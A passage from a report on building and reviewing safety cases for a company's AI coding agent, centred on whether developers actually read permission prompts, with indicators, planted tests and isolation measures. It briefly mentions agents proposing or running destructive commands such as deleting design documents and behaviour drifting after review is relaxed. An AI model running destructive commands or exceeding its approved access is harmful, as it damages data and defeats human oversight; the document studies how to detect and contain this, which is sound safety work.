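The readers' lists overlapped very little, partly because reader A stopped marking one repeated fault in the aircraft separation argument after the first few instances, while reader B marked them all. But each reader also found two different examples of misleading language in that argument that the other did not.

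The overlap between the two readers' findings gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both missed. In the single-airspace argument, reader B found eight fallacies, including four of reader A's ten. If B found the same 40% of all the fallacies, there were about 20 in total, and both readers missed about six. The true number missed may well be higher, since both readers were likely to find the obvious fallacies. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a company with only one reviewer will miss many fallacies.

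Only five of the 45 faults were in the category closest to a missing premise, "omission of key evidence". The most common fault in the aircraft separation argument was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, one claim was that there was direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of the four reasons given for it were only that parts of the training had been specified.

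Both readers did find one gap that resembles the company's. The single-airspace argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. It left out the handover of aircraft from one region's controller to the next, so it needed the unstated premise that handovers are safe. The readers found this gap using only a basic knowledge of fallacies.

The readers worked from GSN diagrams for both aviation arguments and still found faults, so GSN does not prevent faulty reasoning. The waste argument was in prose and had far fewer faults, but it differed from the aviation arguments in too many other ways for the comparison to show much about GSN's effect. The study also had no list of known faults to check the readers' findings against. The researchers had picked arguments they could follow without expert knowledge, and a specialist might have questioned premises that neither reader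 noticed.

Greenwell and colleagues used these results and five general lists of fallacies to build a taxonomy of 33 fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. At least two apply to the company's argument. "Unrepresentative sample" applies because the ten developers may not resemble the 50. "Arguing from ignorance" means treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety without having searched thoroughly for such evidence. Either could lead a reviewer to ask what the developers refused, but neither mentions human review.

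A newer list, in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. It sorts the doubts in six safety arguments into seven categories. One category covers changes in how and where people use a system, including operators who do not follow procedures and monitoring that fails. A reviewer using this list would have to consider whether the 50 developers will read their prompts.

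It is still unclear how much either list helps. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with and without the taxonomy, but their paper reports only the plan. Gohar and colleagues tried their list on a drone safety case they were writing themselves.

### A certified product's safety case

*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), the most useful report from industry, describes BlackBerry QNX's own work on an operating system it makes. Between 2010 and 2016, QNX prepared six assurance cases, writing each one in GSN and again as a Bayesian network, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, QNX added eliminative argumentation to GSN and found more than twenty problems it had previously missed. It fixed some immediately. Others led to thirteen formal requests to the certification body,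 in which QNX admitted a problem and set out a plan to resolve it.

One of the problems concerned code review at QNX, where programmers must publish the results of an automated check when they submit a code change for review. For the earlier cases, staff had asked whether programmers followed this rule. The programmers said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018, staff instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when a programmer had not followed it. Some programmers then said that when reviewers sent code back for changes, programmers did not always publish new results with the revised version. This had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

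The company could change its question in the same way. Most developers will probably say yes if asked whether they read the permission prompts. The company could instead ask when they last approved a command without reading it, and some may remember doing so that morning.

Hobbs had no comparison group. Another look at the same product might have found new problems whatever method QNX used, and the new question might have worked just as well without a diagram. Hobbs accepts that ordinary audits could have found the problems in the report, and says that the missing check results might not be considered important. The report is still better evidence than an invented example, because it compares the same company and product before and after the change, and the earlier cases had passed professional audits.

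### Language models as a source of doubts

Looking for defeaters takes a lot of experienced engineers' time, so researchers have tried using language models. In an early test, Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two safety cases, one claim at a time and with no other information about the systems. One case covered the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams, and the other covered a small drone's battery. People had already written 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. It also suggested five reasonable doubts about the battery that were not on the list, including that the drone might use extra power to avoid interference such as attacking birds.

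The 17 misses are the most relevant result for finding unstated premises. The model had trouble with doubts about an assumption inside a claim. For example, one claim was that the protection system would respond only to the loss of a particular 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could make the system wrongly allow the beam to continue. The model's output did not include this doubt.

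Another early study tested a model's knowledge of the method more than its skill at using it. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) asked the model 22 questions, such as what types of defeater there are. Two experts rated the answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect).

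The model did less well on parts of actual cases. Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, gave it nine fragments and tried four kinds of prompt. Two assessors rated the defeaters from the best kind of prompt, on average, as only "moderately reasonable". Most of the human-written defeaters used for comparison were doubts about claims, and few were about inferences. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether the model could have found UC1, the doubt about an inference that exposed the company's human-review premise.

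NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Eight of the works described a test of how well the models performed, and the survey concluded that none of the tests had shown the models to be effective. Several tests measured whether a model could reproduce examples that people had written, which the model might have seen in training. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what a real safety case needs.

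In a study reported in Viger's *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), eight practitioners used a model to generate defeaters, or reasons for doubt, while developing their safety cases. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their cases, and found the model especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. About 30% of the defeaters in the study came only from the model and about 23% only from people. In a separate assessment of 171 generated defeaters, only about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. Although Viger helped develop the method, this is stronger evidence than a match with an old list of defeaters, because the practitioners could use the results in their own cases.

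Models can also review a whole argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four models apply them to GSN safety cases. Most of the models did fairly well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but some of the models' comments were invented or too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews.

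All these models are well behind the best ones in late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model would miss. A better model may well flag the 10 MHz signal, but people would still have to decide which of the flagged points matter.

### Finding the doubt that matters

A model can find many plausible doubts and still miss the only one that would overturn the conclusion. Gohar and Lutz counted every match equally, so a model could have missed such a doubt and still matched 122 of the 123 defeaters. The practitioners in Viger's study kept the doubts they found useful, but a useful doubt may concern a detail. A better test would remove a premise that an argument's conclusion depends on, then check whether the model's list includes it and whether a reviewer who reads the list picks it out.

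Reviewers may not agree on which doubts are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) measured how well two experts agreed when rating the doubts, or defeaters, generated in Viger's project. The experts had scored how specifically each defeater described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When scoring the reasons given in a case about a car's cruise control, they agreed 56% of the time, slightly less than the 57% or so expected by chance. Experts who disagree about whether a doubt is well explained could easily disagree about whether it is important too.

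Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate defeaters, using those on which the experts had agreed. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means no errors. The software relies partly on how closely a defeater's wording resembles the text of the safety case. Such resemblance is a sensible sign of relevance for most doubts, but relying on it might count against a doubt about something the case never mentions. For example, a defeater about developers' attention would share little wording with three sentences about a trial log.

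False alarms take up reviewers' time. Suppose a model produces 100 doubts and reviewers keep 32. If each of the other 68 takes 15 minutes to reject, reviewers spend 17 hours on them. Viger argues that a mistaken doubt makes engineers too cautious, which is safer than making them too confident. That is true of a single doubt, but an engineer who rejects two out of every three may begin to reject them by habit, just as developers approve prompts by habit. A long list could also make the search seem complete. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model's output differs from finding doubts oneself, and that researchers do not yet know how well people supervise.

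Reviewers can make the list more manageable by supposing that each doubt is true, as in the negation test, and spending most of their time on those that would remove the support for the conclusion. At the company, the doubt that later users will read their prompts would do so, but the doubt that a prompt's description is spelled correctly would not. Graydon and Lehman also suggest a cheaper alternative, giving people a checklist of common defeaters. Future studies should compare models with reviewers who use such a checklist, as well as with unaided reviewers.

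### The three techniques on the company's trial

The techniques need different information and tend to miss different things.

| Technique | What it needs | What it can bring out at the company | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSN | A written argument | The ambiguity of "developer-supervised use", and the step from ten developers to 50 | Any premise the author takes for granted |
| Eliminative argumentation | A written argument, with its inference rules spelled out | The possibility that the trial was clean because developers refused harmful commands | Any doubt that nobody imagines |
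| STPA | A model of how people actually use the agent | What developers know when they approve, how fast they must interrupt, and the effect of automatic approval | Any control action missing from the diagram, and whether the argument depends on it |

GSN depends most on the author noticing the premise, but it helps keep a premise visible once someone has found it. Eliminative argumentation is the most direct way to find the human-review premise in the company's short argument, but the person looking for doubts has to think to consider the developers. Someone who knew nothing about permission prompts might list only technical doubts, such as gaps in the log.

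STPA gives the most detail about human review. Of the three techniques, only STPA would prompt an analyst to add up the seconds a developer needs to stop a deletion. It also takes the most work, and its diagram has to match how developers use the agent. STPA alone can't show what the written argument relies on.

These differences suggest an order for a company that has not yet written its argument:

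1. Watch developers use the agent, check their settings, and draw the control structure from what they do.
2. Carry out the STPA analysis and record its assumptions.
3. Write the argument in GSN, and use the negation test to decide which of those assumptions it must include.
4. Have at least two people look for defeaters separately, and then compare their lists with a model's.
5. Take any new doubts about how people or the agent behave back to the control structure.

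Doing the hazard analysis first also avoids some duplication. Graydon and Lehman ask whether a search for defeaters adds to hazard analysis or replaces it, since some published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power. For example, an analyst could use either method to find that the company's allow-list lets through destructive commands. If STPA has already dealt with such failures, the people looking for defeaters can concentrate on the reasoning, such as the step from ten developers to 50.

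A company that already has a short argument can start by looking for defeaters, which here are other reasons the trial might have been clean. This takes perhaps an hour, and the company can use the answers to decide which parts of the developers' work to model in detail.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Critics object that structured arguments produce documents instead of safety. Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may comment on its presentation and not its reasoning. The three techniques could make this worse, since each adds diagrams or tables.

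The other part of the objection is that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Hobbs thinks GSN encourages this, and cites the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. According to Khakzad Shahandashti, the investigators found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", and that this assumption had fatally undermined its safety case. People who already believe a system is safe have little reason to examine the premises of the argument, and they may never write that belief down.

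The usual reply is that reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did this, and QNX asked its engineers to do the same. Confirmation bias then helps them find evidence against the system. QNX's experience also partly addresses the complaint about paperwork. Once QNX had added eliminative argumentation to GSN, it no longer needed a second version of each case as a Bayesian network, which Hobbs reports saved a significant amount of work.

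The reply is good, but it depends on reviewers who want to find problems. In their taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues warn that an unsystematic search for defeaters can become superficial. An author under pressure to get the agent approved could list ten doubts that are easy to answer and leave out the one about the developers, and the result would look more thorough than the original three sentences. Someone other than the author should therefore raise the doubts, preferably someone with nothing to gain from the agent's approval.

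## What to do with the premise once it is stated

Stating the human-review premise shows what the company's argument depends on, but it doesn't make the developers read the prompts. The company still has to decide what to do about the premise that "the 50 developers will stop destructive commands in time". It has four options, and each would put a different statement in its safety case.

| Treatment | Statement in the safety case |
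|---|---|
| Support the premise with evidence | The 50 developers will stop destructive commands in time, as these test results show |
| Make it a condition of validity | This safety case applies only while every command outside the allow-list waits for a developer's answer |
| Keep it as a monitored assumption | We assume that the 50 developers will stop destructive commands in time, and will act if these measures suggest otherwise |
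| Remove it | No command that the agent can run will destroy data that the company cannot restore |

The company can combine these treatments because the premise contains several claims that can fail in different ways. For instance, it could make the approval setting a condition and monitor whether developers read what they approve.

### Testing the reviewers

Evidence is the right treatment when the company can test its developers and has reason to expect good results. It could plant harmless imitations of destructive commands among their ordinary prompts and count the refusals. To be 95% confident that the developers refuse at least 95% of such commands, it would need 59 refusals in a row, because a team that refused less often would do this less than 5% of the time. If the developers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would refuse about seven of the first 50.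 The company would then know that its premise was false and have to choose another treatment.

Some of the evidence may not exist when the company writes its argument. For this situation, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, propose that the company list all the evidence that could answer a doubt, mark the items that are not yet available, and state how much confidence each combination would give. In one example, the doubt is that a sorting routine has a defect. Code inspection and unit tests give moderate confidence that it has none. A formal proof would raise this to high confidence, but nobody has produced one yet.

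The company could do the same for the doubt that developers approve commands without reading them. Records of how long developers take to answer might give low confidence, a planted test moderate confidence, and a second test six months later high confidence. These levels are judgment calls, but they show readers how little the company claims today and what would justify claiming more.

### A safety case that can lapse

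It is right to treat the premise as a condition when the company can enforce it, or can tell at once that it no longer holds, and is prepared to stop using the agent if that happens. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) gives the example of companies that operate self-driving cars only in good weather and halt them when the weather gets worse.

An approval setting is easy to observe, because an administrator can lock it and software can check it every hour. Attention is much harder to observe, so a safety case that applied only "while developers read every prompt" could lapse on a busy afternoon without anyone knowing. The company should therefore limit the condition to settings and deal with reading in another way. It should also name someone who will withdraw the agent if the condition fails, since otherwise the developers will probably keep using it.

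### Doing without the reviewer

The company should remove the premise from its safety argument when a mistake would be irreversible, when a person would be too slow to prevent it, or when developers miss too many mistakes in tests. It could do this by giving the agent copies of the company's databases, withholding the passwords for the live ones, and keeping hourly backups that the agent can't reach.

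The negation test can confirm that the argument no longer depends on the premise. Suppose that all 50 developers approve whatever they are shown. The agent might wreck a copy, but the company could restore any data it lost, so the conclusion about destructive commands still holds. However, the agent can no longer work on live systems. Backups also can't undo a password leak, so that hazard needs its own argument.

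The new argument depends on the agent being isolated, and that premise could also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests that its models had been told were simulations. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, so what the models had been told was false, and no one noticed. The company should therefore try to reach a live database from inside the agent's environment, and try again whenever the environment changes.

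### Planning for an assumption to fail

Monitoring suits a premise that is plausible today but could weaken, if the company can notice the change and respond before it suffers a serious loss. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed the method at RAND, a research organization, to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). Army planners had been extending current trends into a single likely future, which became risky once the Cold War ended. The researchers proposed starting instead with the assumptions behind existing plans.

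The planners first identify the important assumptions. They count an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan, which is close to the negation test for a premise. They then ask which of these could fail within the period they are planning for. In a later book, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* calls the assumptions that pass both tests "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". For each of these, the planners define:

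- **Shaping actions**, which are usually meant to keep the assumption true.
- **Hedging actions**, which prepare the organization for its failure.
- **Signposts**, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.

Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedging actions by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed. The company might imagine that its developers have approved everything for a month. It would then wish it had tested its backups, listed the passwords to cancel, and given someone the authority to switch off the agent, all of which it can do now. Shaping actions would include locking the approval setting and making each prompt name the database the command will change.

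Leveson (2015) adapted the method to engineering in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, using STPA to find the assumptions. In this approach, a leading indicator is a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak. Leveson uses signposts only for changes that designers can foresee, such as new construction at a plant. For the company, these would include a new version of the agent or a new default setting from the vendor. Checks during operation are meant to catch unforeseen changes.

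Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail. Estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. Boeing assumed that a battery problem on its 787 aircraft would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Leveson argues that the list of assumptions can be kept manageable even though almost any of them could fail, because shaping and hedging actions can handle most of them and the severity of the hazard can determine which of the others matter most. An analysis of NASA's safety organization produced 250 risks, most of which did not need continual checking.

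Leveson wants each indicator to be tied to an assumption, with a statement of how and when someone will check it and what they will do if the assumption has failed. Deciding on the response in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. A long list of measurements can't replace these checks. NASA's Space Shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and none of them helped to predict the accident. Leveson also suggests that an independent group may need to do the checking, because project managers are under pressure to finish the work.

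Some evidence indicates that the approach is practical. Leveson reports that researchers used a related method at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the staff had not been using. The plant adopted 14. This suggests the method can find signs that managers consider worth watching, but it doesn't show that watching them prevented an accident.

### Three indicators for the company

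The company could use the following indicators. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions with automatic approval, checked daily | Any session that can reach live data | Cut off the agent's access to live data that day, and find out why the setting changed |
| Share of prompts to write or delete data that developers answer in under two seconds, checked weekly | More than 20% | Run the planted test early, and move routine work to a sandbox where it needs fewer prompts |
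| Refusals of 50 planted commands, one for each developer, checked monthly | Fewer than 45 | Restrict the agent to copied data until the developers pass a new test |

The share of sessions with automatic approval could be zero even if hardly any commands reach a person, because a session still counts as manual when a developer has written a rule that allows, say, all Python commands. A low share can also mislead, because one long automatic session may contain more commands than 20 short manual ones. The company should also count the commands that run without a person's approval.

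Time per prompt is easy to record but is only a rough sign of whether developers read the prompt. A developer may leave a prompt open for an hour during lunch, or recognize a familiar command and answer correctly in a second. Developers who know about the two-second threshold might wait it out before they press "approve". A long average time is therefore weak evidence of care, though a sudden fall in answering time is still worth investigating.

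Planted commands come closest to testing the premise itself, but even if developers can't tell them from real ones, the monthly sample is small. A team that refuses 95% of planted commands on average would fall below the threshold in about 4% of months by chance. A team that had slipped to 90%, and so was missing twice as many, would still pass in about 62% of months. The company should look at several months together rather than treat one pass as proof that nothing has changed.

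People who don't like the results can also change the threshold. Leveson describes how the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, turned off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical before its disastrous gas leak in 1984. The plant also raised the alarm's temperature threshold, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. The company would be doing something similar if it responded to a bad week by changing its limit from two seconds to one.

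### Keeping the argument up to date

An indicator can show that developers are answering faster, but not why. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a process for examining the assumptions behind such changes. Designers or evaluators use two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to assess how well a system's design helps people anticipate and control it in various scenarios. They document the context in which each assumption about people holds. They repeat the process on a schedule to update the evidence in the safety case, and whenever they see a sign that the case may need revision.

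The company might run this exercise every three months and whenever an indicator crosses its threshold. In one scenario, an agent might move from a test database to the live one in the middle of a task. The evaluators would ask whether anything on the screen lets the developer anticipate the move. If nothing does, telling developers to read more carefully won't solve the problem.

The company also needs a way to update its argument with the results. Diemert defines a dynamic assurance case as one that evolves with the system and whose owners reassess their confidence after every change. In a rail project Diemert describes, an automated process adds new test evidence to the safety case, and an independent assessor reviews each version, focusing on the latest changes.

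Diemert's own method, Certus, lets authors express confidence in words, such as "very high belief", and write rules that carry it from the evidence up to the top claim. A rule can depend on the value of an indicator. For example, the company could specify high belief in the human-review premise when developers refuse at least 45 of 50 planted commands, and low belief otherwise. A month with fewer than 45 refusals would then lower the stated belief in every claim that depended on the premise. Diemert tested Certus with a series of analyses and a case study to check properties such as whether it can handle large arguments. But someone still has to judge that 45 refusals justify high belief, and the software will apply the rule whether or not that judgment is right.

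### What changes with one setting

If the company switches its 50 developers from permission prompts to automatic approval, much of the argument loses its support, even though the agent, the developers and the trial log stay the same.

| Claim | After the switch | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive command ran in the trial | Still true, but the trial used prompts | A trial of automatic approval on copied data |
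| Developers will stop destructive commands in time | They can only interrupt commands, not refuse them | Timed tests of interruption during ordinary work |
| Developers recognize and refuse planted commands | No longer relevant, since they see no prompts | Tests of the classifier, if one now approves commands |
| The log is complete | Uncertain, if it was a log of prompts | A check against the command history on each machine |
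| The company can restore its data from backups | Still supported, but now more important | A new restoration test that allows for more frequent damage |

How the company treated the premise determines how soon anyone notices the change. If it made the prompts a condition of the safety case's validity, the case lapses immediately. If it monitors the premise, the daily check should find the change within a day. If it only supported the premise with test results, the safety case looks the same as before, and someone has to remember that the results came from a different arrangement. If it removed the premise, the change doesn't affect the conclusion about destructive commands.

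Several people need to know before the switch. The owner of the safety case must revise it, and the manager who approved the agent must decide whether the approval still stands. Developers need to know that the absence of prompts no longer means the agent has proposed nothing risky. The people who run the databases and backups need to know because they may now be the last safeguard. So do any team whose safety case cites this one and any customers the company has promised that a person reviews the agent's actions.

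When the vendor makes the change, the company may get little notice. Someone should therefore be responsible for reading the vendor's release notes, and an administrator should lock the setting so that a new default does not apply automatically.

### What laws and experts ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. A person must be able to override or reverse the system's output and "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button". According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. Article 14 is one of those duties, so it does not apply yet.

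Article 14 may never apply to the company's coding agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act doesn't define "agent" and that the legal duties attached to an agent depend on what it does. The paper classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but associates coding agents mainly with transparency rules and, in some cases, with product security law. If the company's personnel department began using the same agent to rank applicants, the company would have to look at Article 14 again.

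Even where Article 14 applies, it would not establish the human-review premise. In the earlier example of the deleted design documents, the developer could interrupt the agent, but not in time.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, asks organizations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, which include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user. The company could use that list to choose which approval prompts to keep.

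More than 100 contributors from 13 countries addressed the same question in a consensus report on AI safety after a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They think people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action, and say that developers can relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate their reliability. This approach is compatible with Article 14, since a person can keep a stop button without approving each action. But neither text sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch harmful actions.

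### Whether an agent can earn its autonomy under review

The proposal to relax approval gradually is sensible, and much better than giving every agent full autonomy from the start, but it is hard to decide what counts as demonstrated reliability. A clean log produced under review is not enough because, as the earlier p(1 − rs) calculation showed, a dangerous agent with attentive reviewers can have the same record as a harmless one.

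Reading the refused prompts would help, but it has limits too. Suppose the company finds that all 16,000 prompts in the trial were harmless. An agent that made one harmful proposal in about 5,300 would still have a 5% chance of producing that result. The 50 developers would generate 80,000 requests in the next eight weeks. With such an agent, about 15 of those would be harmful, and automatic approval would let them all run. Whether the company can accept this possibility depends on what those commands could damage.

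The record may also stop being representative once review ends. Developers may give a trusted agent riskier work. During the trial, a reviewer's early refusal may have turned the agent away from a plan that would have led to worse commands later, and no log would show those commands. A new version of the agent may also behave differently. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if their behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

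Before relying on the agent to work without review, the company can get more direct evidence of its reliability by letting it run without approval where it can do little harm. The company could start with copied data and have people examine the commands afterward. If the results were good, it could extend automatic approval to easily reversible actions on live systems and keep approval prompts for irreversible ones.

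When a company relaxes the approval requirement for an agent's commands, it no longer gets the refusals that were part of its evidence for doing so. Unless it regularly examines a sample of the commands instead, it can't tell whether the looser requirement is still justified.
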